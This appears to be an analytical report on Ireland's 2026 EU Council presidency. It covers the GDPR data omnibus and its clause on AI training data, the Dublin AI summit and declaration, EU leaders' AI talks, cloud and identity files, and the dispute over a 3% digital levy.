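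noyb went too far in September when it wrote that companies would no longer have to weigh interests case by case. Article 88bis relies on the GDPR's general provision on legitimate interest, and the balancing test is part of that provision. KIberblick likewise concludes that the test survives. ETUCE put the danger more carefully: by naming AI development in the law, the EU might create a presumption in its favour and tilt the balance before anyone looks at the particular case.

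The claim doesn't hold for the GDPR as a whole, because the Council refused the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which would have affected every industry. The Council also added limits on sensitive data, the GDPR's specially protected categories such as health and ethnicity. The exception for such data applies only when it ends up in a training set incidentally, not when a company sets out to collect it. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. These duties are similar to those the Commission had proposed.

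The limits on sensitive data and the return of legitimate interest in May both began under the Cypriot presidency. But the Irish presidency turned a passage in a recital into an article, and its first draft left out safeguards that the Commission had been willing to accept.

### A post from 2014

Suppose a woman posted publicly on a social network in 2014 about starting a new job, and a friend mentioned her diabetes in a comment. She has never used an AI service. In 2026 a developer copies the page, with her name on it, to train a language model.

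Under today's GDPR, the developer would probably rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board adopted for consultation on 7 July, set three conditions. The developer must pursue a legitimate interest and must need personal data for it, and the woman's interests must not override that interest. The board advises developers to consider synthetic data first, filter out certain kinds of information and avoid websites that clearly oppose scraping. The developer may not have to tell her individually if that would take disproportionate effort. If she finds out, she can object, but she must explain why her situation justifies it.

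The comment about her diabetes is more of a problem. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but her friend published this comment.

Under the Commission's text, the GDPR would state that training AI may be a legitimate purpose, but developers would still have to weigh the interests of the people whose data they use. Those people could object without giving a reason. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting health data and to remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

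The Council's version would give the developer the same help with the main post. The woman would again have to give reasons for her objection, and the developer might be able to refuse it. The developer's duties regarding the comment about her diabetes would be much the same as under the Commission's text.

None of the three requires her consent. Even the Commission's unconditional right would help her only if she knew that the developer had her post, and an AI company is unlikely to contact someone who has no account with it. The right would have been more useful to someone who uses the developer's products and can object in the settings. For the woman in the example, filtering before training probably matters more, but neither version of the clause prescribes it in detail.

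### The rest of the mandate

Part of the Commission's idea about personal data returned in a new Article 25a. According to KIberblick, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the person behind it. If that recipient passes the data to someone who can, it would become personal again. Companies that process data on another's behalf would always be covered by the GDPR, and the EDPB would explain how to pseudonymise and anonymise data properly. An AI developer that buys pseudonymised medical records might therefore not have to follow the GDPR when using them, depending on what else it knows. Social media posts are harder to pseudonymise, since searching for a sentence can reveal its author.

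The Council rejected the Commission's most ambitious proposal on cookies, which would have made websites respect a choice that users made once, for example in their browser, and spared users many of the banners. Germany and France had warned of harm to European business. The mandate instead keeps the ePrivacy Directive and adds to the list of cookies that need no consent, such as those for security or for a site's own anonymous visitor statistics. Users could refuse other cookies with one click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for four months, compared with six in the Commission's proposal. Since these rules are in a directive, governments would have 24 months to put them into national law.

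The mandate also changes how companies report cyberattacks and data leaks. The Commission wanted one entry point for the whole EU, whereas the Council wants one in each member state, with an information point at EU level. A company could still use one channel for several laws, but firms that operate in many countries would gain less. At present, companies must report a leak of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to pose any risk. Under the mandate, they would have 96 hours and would have to report a leak only if it was likely to put people at high risk, so the authorities would no longer hear about many lower-risk leaks. The data protection authorities nevertheless supported both a higher threshold and a longer deadline in February, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides from the privacy professionals' association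 IAPP.

### Who voted against it

Accounts of Germany's position differ. noyb wrote that the Council had approved the AI clause "with the support of Germany". But Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also for netzpolitik.org, that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate.

Both accounts can be right, because governments voted on the whole text rather than on each article. Germany's own comments show that it wanted looser rules on AI and personal data, and it reportedly voted no for other reasons. It thought the mandate protected trade secrets too weakly, and it had wanted an impact assessment beforehand. It also preferred a three-month pause between cookie requests. Rudl's account is more reliable on the vote itself because it names all three opponents, while noyb was describing who had backed the clause.

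The vote is therefore a poor measure of opinion on Article 88bis. Of the three governments that voted against the mandate, only Estonia's had reportedly objected to the clause. Spain, Bulgaria and Latvia had also objected, but none of them is reported to have voted against the mandate. The three opponents together have about a fifth of the EU's population, well short of what is needed to block a text.

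### "Digital expropriation"

Schrems called the mandate "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb objects that companies would use messages and posts for AI without asking the people who wrote them years ago for quite different purposes. The group also expects the largest American companies to gain most, because few European firms have comparable stores of data or the money to exploit them.

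Irish ministers presented the mandate as a saving for business. White quotes Thomas Byrne, the European affairs minister, as saying it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while keeping established policy goals. Helen McEntee, the foreign minister, said it would cut administrative burdens while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". In the remarks White reports, neither minister addresses what happens to someone whose data a company uses for training.

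The better argument for the clause is legal certainty. If developers can already rely on legitimate interest, Article 88bis would mainly save them from defending the principle in each country. It would also be hard to see the clause as an expropriation, since companies already train on such data. But companies gain certainty only to the extent that authorities and courts become less able to rule against them. The clause will either change little and disappoint the businesses that asked for it, or tilt the balancing test in developers' favour, as its opponents fear. Lawmakers could settle this by stating in the article that each use must still pass the full test.

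The data protection authorities' February opinion gives the Council only limited support. The authorities accepted a clause with safeguards, but the proposal they reviewed included an unconditional right to object, which the mandate lacks.

### Parliament

Trilogues cannot begin until Parliament has a position, and its two lead negotiators are far apart. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, told an event held by the consumer organisation BEUC that for her there were "no compromises on data protection" and that she could not imagine Europe becoming more competitive by eroding fundamental rights. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, told a *Financial Times* event that "we need a real deregulation agenda". She believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. But she shares some of noyb's concern about who benefits, and wants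 to include European data in trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least pay for it.

In early October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft report. Stroebele Romero gave February 2027 as the date for Parliament's position, and Rudl repeated it after the Council's vote. On that timetable Ireland will miss its target of an agreement by the end of 2026. Lithuania would then run the negotiations, as the academics who wanted Ireland to step aside had proposed, but it would use the mandate that Ireland drafted.

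## October to December 2026: the Dublin AI summit, the digital tax and the other files

On 14 October 2026, a week before the Council agreed its mandate on the data omnibus, the Irish government held the International AI Summit it had promised in June. The enterprise department organised the event at the Royal Dublin Society, a conference and exhibition venue, and expected about 1,500 invited guests. The summit produced a declaration but no legislation. EU leaders came to Dublin in November for their own discussion of AI, and by the end of that month Ireland was in an open dispute over a proposed EU tax on technology companies.

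### The summit of 14 October

Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said in an announcement from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) that the summit would discuss how AI could "supercharge both domestic and EU competitiveness" and show off the companies working on AI in Ireland. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *International AI Summit*, the official event page, described it more broadly as a "strategic dialogue" among policymakers, researchers, innovators and business leaders on using AI responsibly.

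The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, opened the summit with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Virkkunen described Europe as a future "AI continent" and pointed to the EU's investment in AI factories, computing centres built around supercomputers. She also said that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermine trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). A co-founder of Google DeepMind called recent incidents "early warning shots" of the harm AI could do.

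The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026) reports that Martin urged critics to focus on the positives and announced a new forum on AI's effects in the workplace. His message about jobs was awkwardly timed, because a large public sector strike had closed the country's schools and delegates had to pass a picket line to get in. The government also launched a start-up incubator and a cabinet subcommittee. Like the forum, these were domestic measures that did not require the EU presidency.

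### Who was invited to speak

Business had 37 of the 45 speaking slots (82%) at the Dublin AI summit, according to *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026). The other eight went to three European commissioners, the Taoiseach, three Irish ministers and one trade unionist. The agenda listed no academics or civil society organisations. A panel on AI in patient care consisted of representatives from three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides, with nobody from a health authority or a patients' group.

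The trade unionist was a late addition. Irish unions had complained in July that workers had no representative, and members of the Irish parliament later raised the same point with the responsible minister at a committee hearing. The organisers then gave the Communications Workers' Union half of a ten-minute slot shared with an employers' group. Members of the union helped organise a two-day "Workers' AI Counter Summit" with groups such as Oxfam and the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19.

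Burke's account of the summit was therefore accurate, and the event page's was not. A government may reasonably hold a trade fair for an industry that matters to its economy. But Carolan (2026) reports in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* that the Irish government allocated €341,000 to this one from its presidency budget and did not disclose what two other state agencies contributed. Several people at the summit told her they thought it was mostly national branding.

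The summit's timing is a more serious objection than its cost. Ambassadors had discussed the data omnibus on 7 October and were about to settle a text on how companies may use personal data for AI. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all had speakers at the summit, which an undisclosed number of European officials attended, and the government had not published the guest list. But the summit cannot explain the mandate's AI clause, which had been in the Irish draft since 3 September. If the companies influenced that clause, they did so earlier and through other channels.

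### The Dublin Declaration

Smyth, the minister of state for AI, signed the *Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence* for Ireland. The signatories promise to make Europe less dependent on others in critical areas and to help its organisations keep "effective control" of their data, their knowledge and the AI they use. The government called it a shared vision for Europe. The declaration does not change EU law. Italy and Spain, two of the largest member states, did not sign it.

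In *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* (2026), TechCentral.ie columnist Marie Boran objects that the declaration neither defines sovereignty nor names the country Europe depends on. For Ireland, that country is clearly the United States. Boran cites a KPMG study for the enterprise department that counted 72 operational data centre buildings in Ireland. Nine sites account for 88% of their computing capacity, and KPMG names Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft as examples of operators. After signing the declaration, Smyth introduced the morning's keynote speaker, Microsoft president Brad Smith.

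Boran's conclusion that Ireland is being two-faced is a little harsh, since a country can want European alternatives and keep its American employers. But the declaration lets a government pursue both aims without saying which it would choose if they conflicted.

### EU leaders discuss AI

On 13 November the leaders of the 27 member states met informally in Dublin. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, wrote in his invitation that AI now needed "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level". The European Council, made up of national leaders, is separate from the Council that Ireland chairs. At informal meetings, leaders exchange views but do not adopt formal conclusions.

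*Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) describes a two-part agenda. The first part was how Europe could become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI, and the second was the technology's risks and what Europe could contribute to international rules for advanced systems. The leaders were to hear briefings from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

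The second part paid more attention to safety than the October part, whose theme was competitiveness. It also touched on a disagreement with Washington. Virkkunen had said in September that the Commission would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American resistance, and the EU has backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor it. The White House prefers voluntary commitments and had announced a safety accord with six American AI and chip companies, five of which were on stage at the October summit.

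On the first part, Europe's main problem was money. The EU plans to build seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres with the advanced chips needed for AI. The Commission promised to mobilise €20 billion for such sites as part of a €200 billion investment programme. But the plan had stalled by November because governments could not agree how much of the next EU budget should go to competitiveness, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

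### Cloud computing and dependence on American suppliers

The Cloud and AI Development Act is the legislative part of the same effort. The Commission announced it in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The act is also meant to make Europe less dependent on outside suppliers, which can conflict with the first aim.

Suppose a French hospital moves its patient records to a Microsoft data centre in Dublin. The computers are in the EU, and a new site like this would add to the EU's computing capacity. But under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can compel an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Lawmakers who mainly want more computing power in Europe should therefore welcome the data centre, while those who want European control would have to favour suppliers not subject to American law, at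 least for sensitive data.

Governments have already argued about this in talks on an EU security certificate for cloud services. France wanted the highest level to require immunity from foreign law, and several governments that put more weight on trade, including the Netherlands and Ireland, objected. Ireland has a clear interest because, as the KPMG figures show, it hosts a great deal of American-owned capacity, while the EU has placed its AI factories in countries such as Finland, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Ireland gets only an "antenna", meant to complement those factories.

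Ireland had promised only a progress report on the act, so later presidencies will probably have to find a common position on ownership.

### Wallets, age checks and networks

The European Business Wallet, on which Ireland promised to advance trilogues, is a proposal for companies and is separate from the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which is already law. Each government must offer its own identity wallet by the end of December 2026, a deadline that The Irish Times' *With EU presidency, Ireland has chance to implement digital identity wallet* (2026) treats as a test for Ireland. Ireland has the same task here as the other 26 governments, and the presidency gives it no special power.

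The identity wallet also matters for child safety. A website that must keep out children usually has to ask for an identity document or estimate the visitor's age from a photograph, and either method can reveal far more than the site needs. With a wallet, users could confirm that they are over a certain age without giving a name or date of birth. Ireland promised to promote privacy-preserving checks of this kind. A new EU law would still be needed to settle whether there should be a common EU age and what it should be.

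Events in the autumn were also relevant to two less prominent files. Carolan reports that hackers attacked supermarket refrigeration systems across Europe, raising temperatures in some coolers to 50°C and affecting 13 shops in Ireland. The EU is revising its Cybersecurity Act partly because of products like these, which are connected to the internet and bought from outside suppliers. Ireland had set no end point for that file.

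The other file is the Mobile Satellite Services Decision, on frequencies for links between satellites and mobile devices. Governments now have a stronger reason to care who gets those frequencies, because in October Elon Musk's SpaceX slowed the satellite connections of Ukrainian drones, and a planned European alternative to its Starlink network is not expected before 2029. Ireland's target is a Council position by 31 December. It had not promised one for the much larger Digital Networks Act.

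On 3 December, industry ministers discussed the One Europe, One Market Roadmap, which sets the target dates for several of these laws. They also debated the principles of better regulation and a new public procurement act, according to the Council of the European Union's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). Procurement rules could matter as much for cloud services as the cloud act, because public authorities are large customers and the rules determine whether they may prefer a European supplier.

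### The 3% digital levy

The dispute over the tax began with the EU's next seven-year budget, for 2028 to 2034. In October the Irish presidency proposed a compromise about €140 billion smaller than the Commission's plan. Other governments widely criticised it, and Thomas Byrne, the European affairs minister, defended it. Costa's own draft, published around 21 November, cut another €40 billion, though spending would still rise by about a quarter from current levels, according to The Irish Times' *António Costa revives EU digital tax proposal* (2026).

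To help pay for this, Costa proposed an EU-wide levy of 3% on the digital revenues of large technology companies. Governments could then spend more through the EU without sharply raising their own contributions, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach fights CAP cuts and rejects digital tax* (2026). France, which has had a national digital tax since 2019, was the most notable supporter when leaders met in Brussels that week. Supporters of such taxes generally argue that technology companies earn money from users in every country but pay most of their European tax where they book their profits, which is often Ireland.

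Unlike a tax on profit, a levy on revenue doesn't depend on how profitable a company is. A company with €10 billion in taxable digital revenue would owe €300 million, which is 7.5% of a €4 billion profit but 60% of a €500 million profit. This makes the levy hard to avoid by moving profits, but it also takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins.

Ireland has two reasons to object. The Irish Times' *Alarm bells will have gone off in Dublin* (2026) notes that more money for the EU from companies such as Google could mean less for the Irish state. For example, if companies could deduct the levy from their taxable profits, every €100 million they paid to the EU could cost Ireland up to €15 million at its 15% rate for large groups. The second reason is that Donald Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies. Ibec, Ireland's main business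 lobby, wrote to Martin of its "deep concern" and warned of a "severe risk" of provoking him, according to The Irish Times' *‘Severe risk’ proposed EU digital tax provokes Trump, business lobby warns Martin* (2026).

In public, ministers have talked mostly about competitiveness. Martin said the tax "flies in the face of the entire momentum towards increased European competitiveness". On 2 December Byrne promised that Ireland would oppose it, and Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) quotes him calling it "self-defeating" to damage "the ability of business to compete and employ people". That argument applies to any tax on business and does not explain why this one would do more damage than the alternatives of higher national contributions or a smaller budget.

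### Chairing the talks and opposing the tax

Ireland can do both because a country keeps its own position while it holds the presidency. Its ministers chair the Council's work on the budget, but the national leaders negotiate the main deal. Costa chairs their meetings, and his draft includes the levy. Martin takes part as one of 27 leaders. He can also veto the levy, because a new source of EU revenue needs the agreement of every government and then approval in every member state. A 3% digital tax that the Commission proposed in 2018 failed because it lacked unanimous support, and Ireland was among its opponents.

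This conflict differs from the one critics saw in the data omnibus, where they suspected Ireland of using the chair's drafting powers to help technology companies, a charge that is hard to prove or disprove. This time Ireland has declared its interest, so other governments can discount what it says. But Byrne defended the presidency's compromise as a broker in October, and in December he was campaigning against part of its successor. Governments that want the levy have little reason to treat him as neutral on how to fill the gap without it.

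Ireland's aims also conflict. It has made a budget deal its overarching priority, but it wants to protect the Common Agricultural Policy, the source of most of its EU money. Farm leaders say Costa's draft would already cut that policy by nearly 15% before inflation. If Ireland blocks the levy, someone must pay more or the EU must spend less, and farm subsidies are one of the largest items left to cut. Leaders could agree at their December summit. If they do not, Lithuania will chair the ministers' side of the talks from January, and Ireland will still have its veto.
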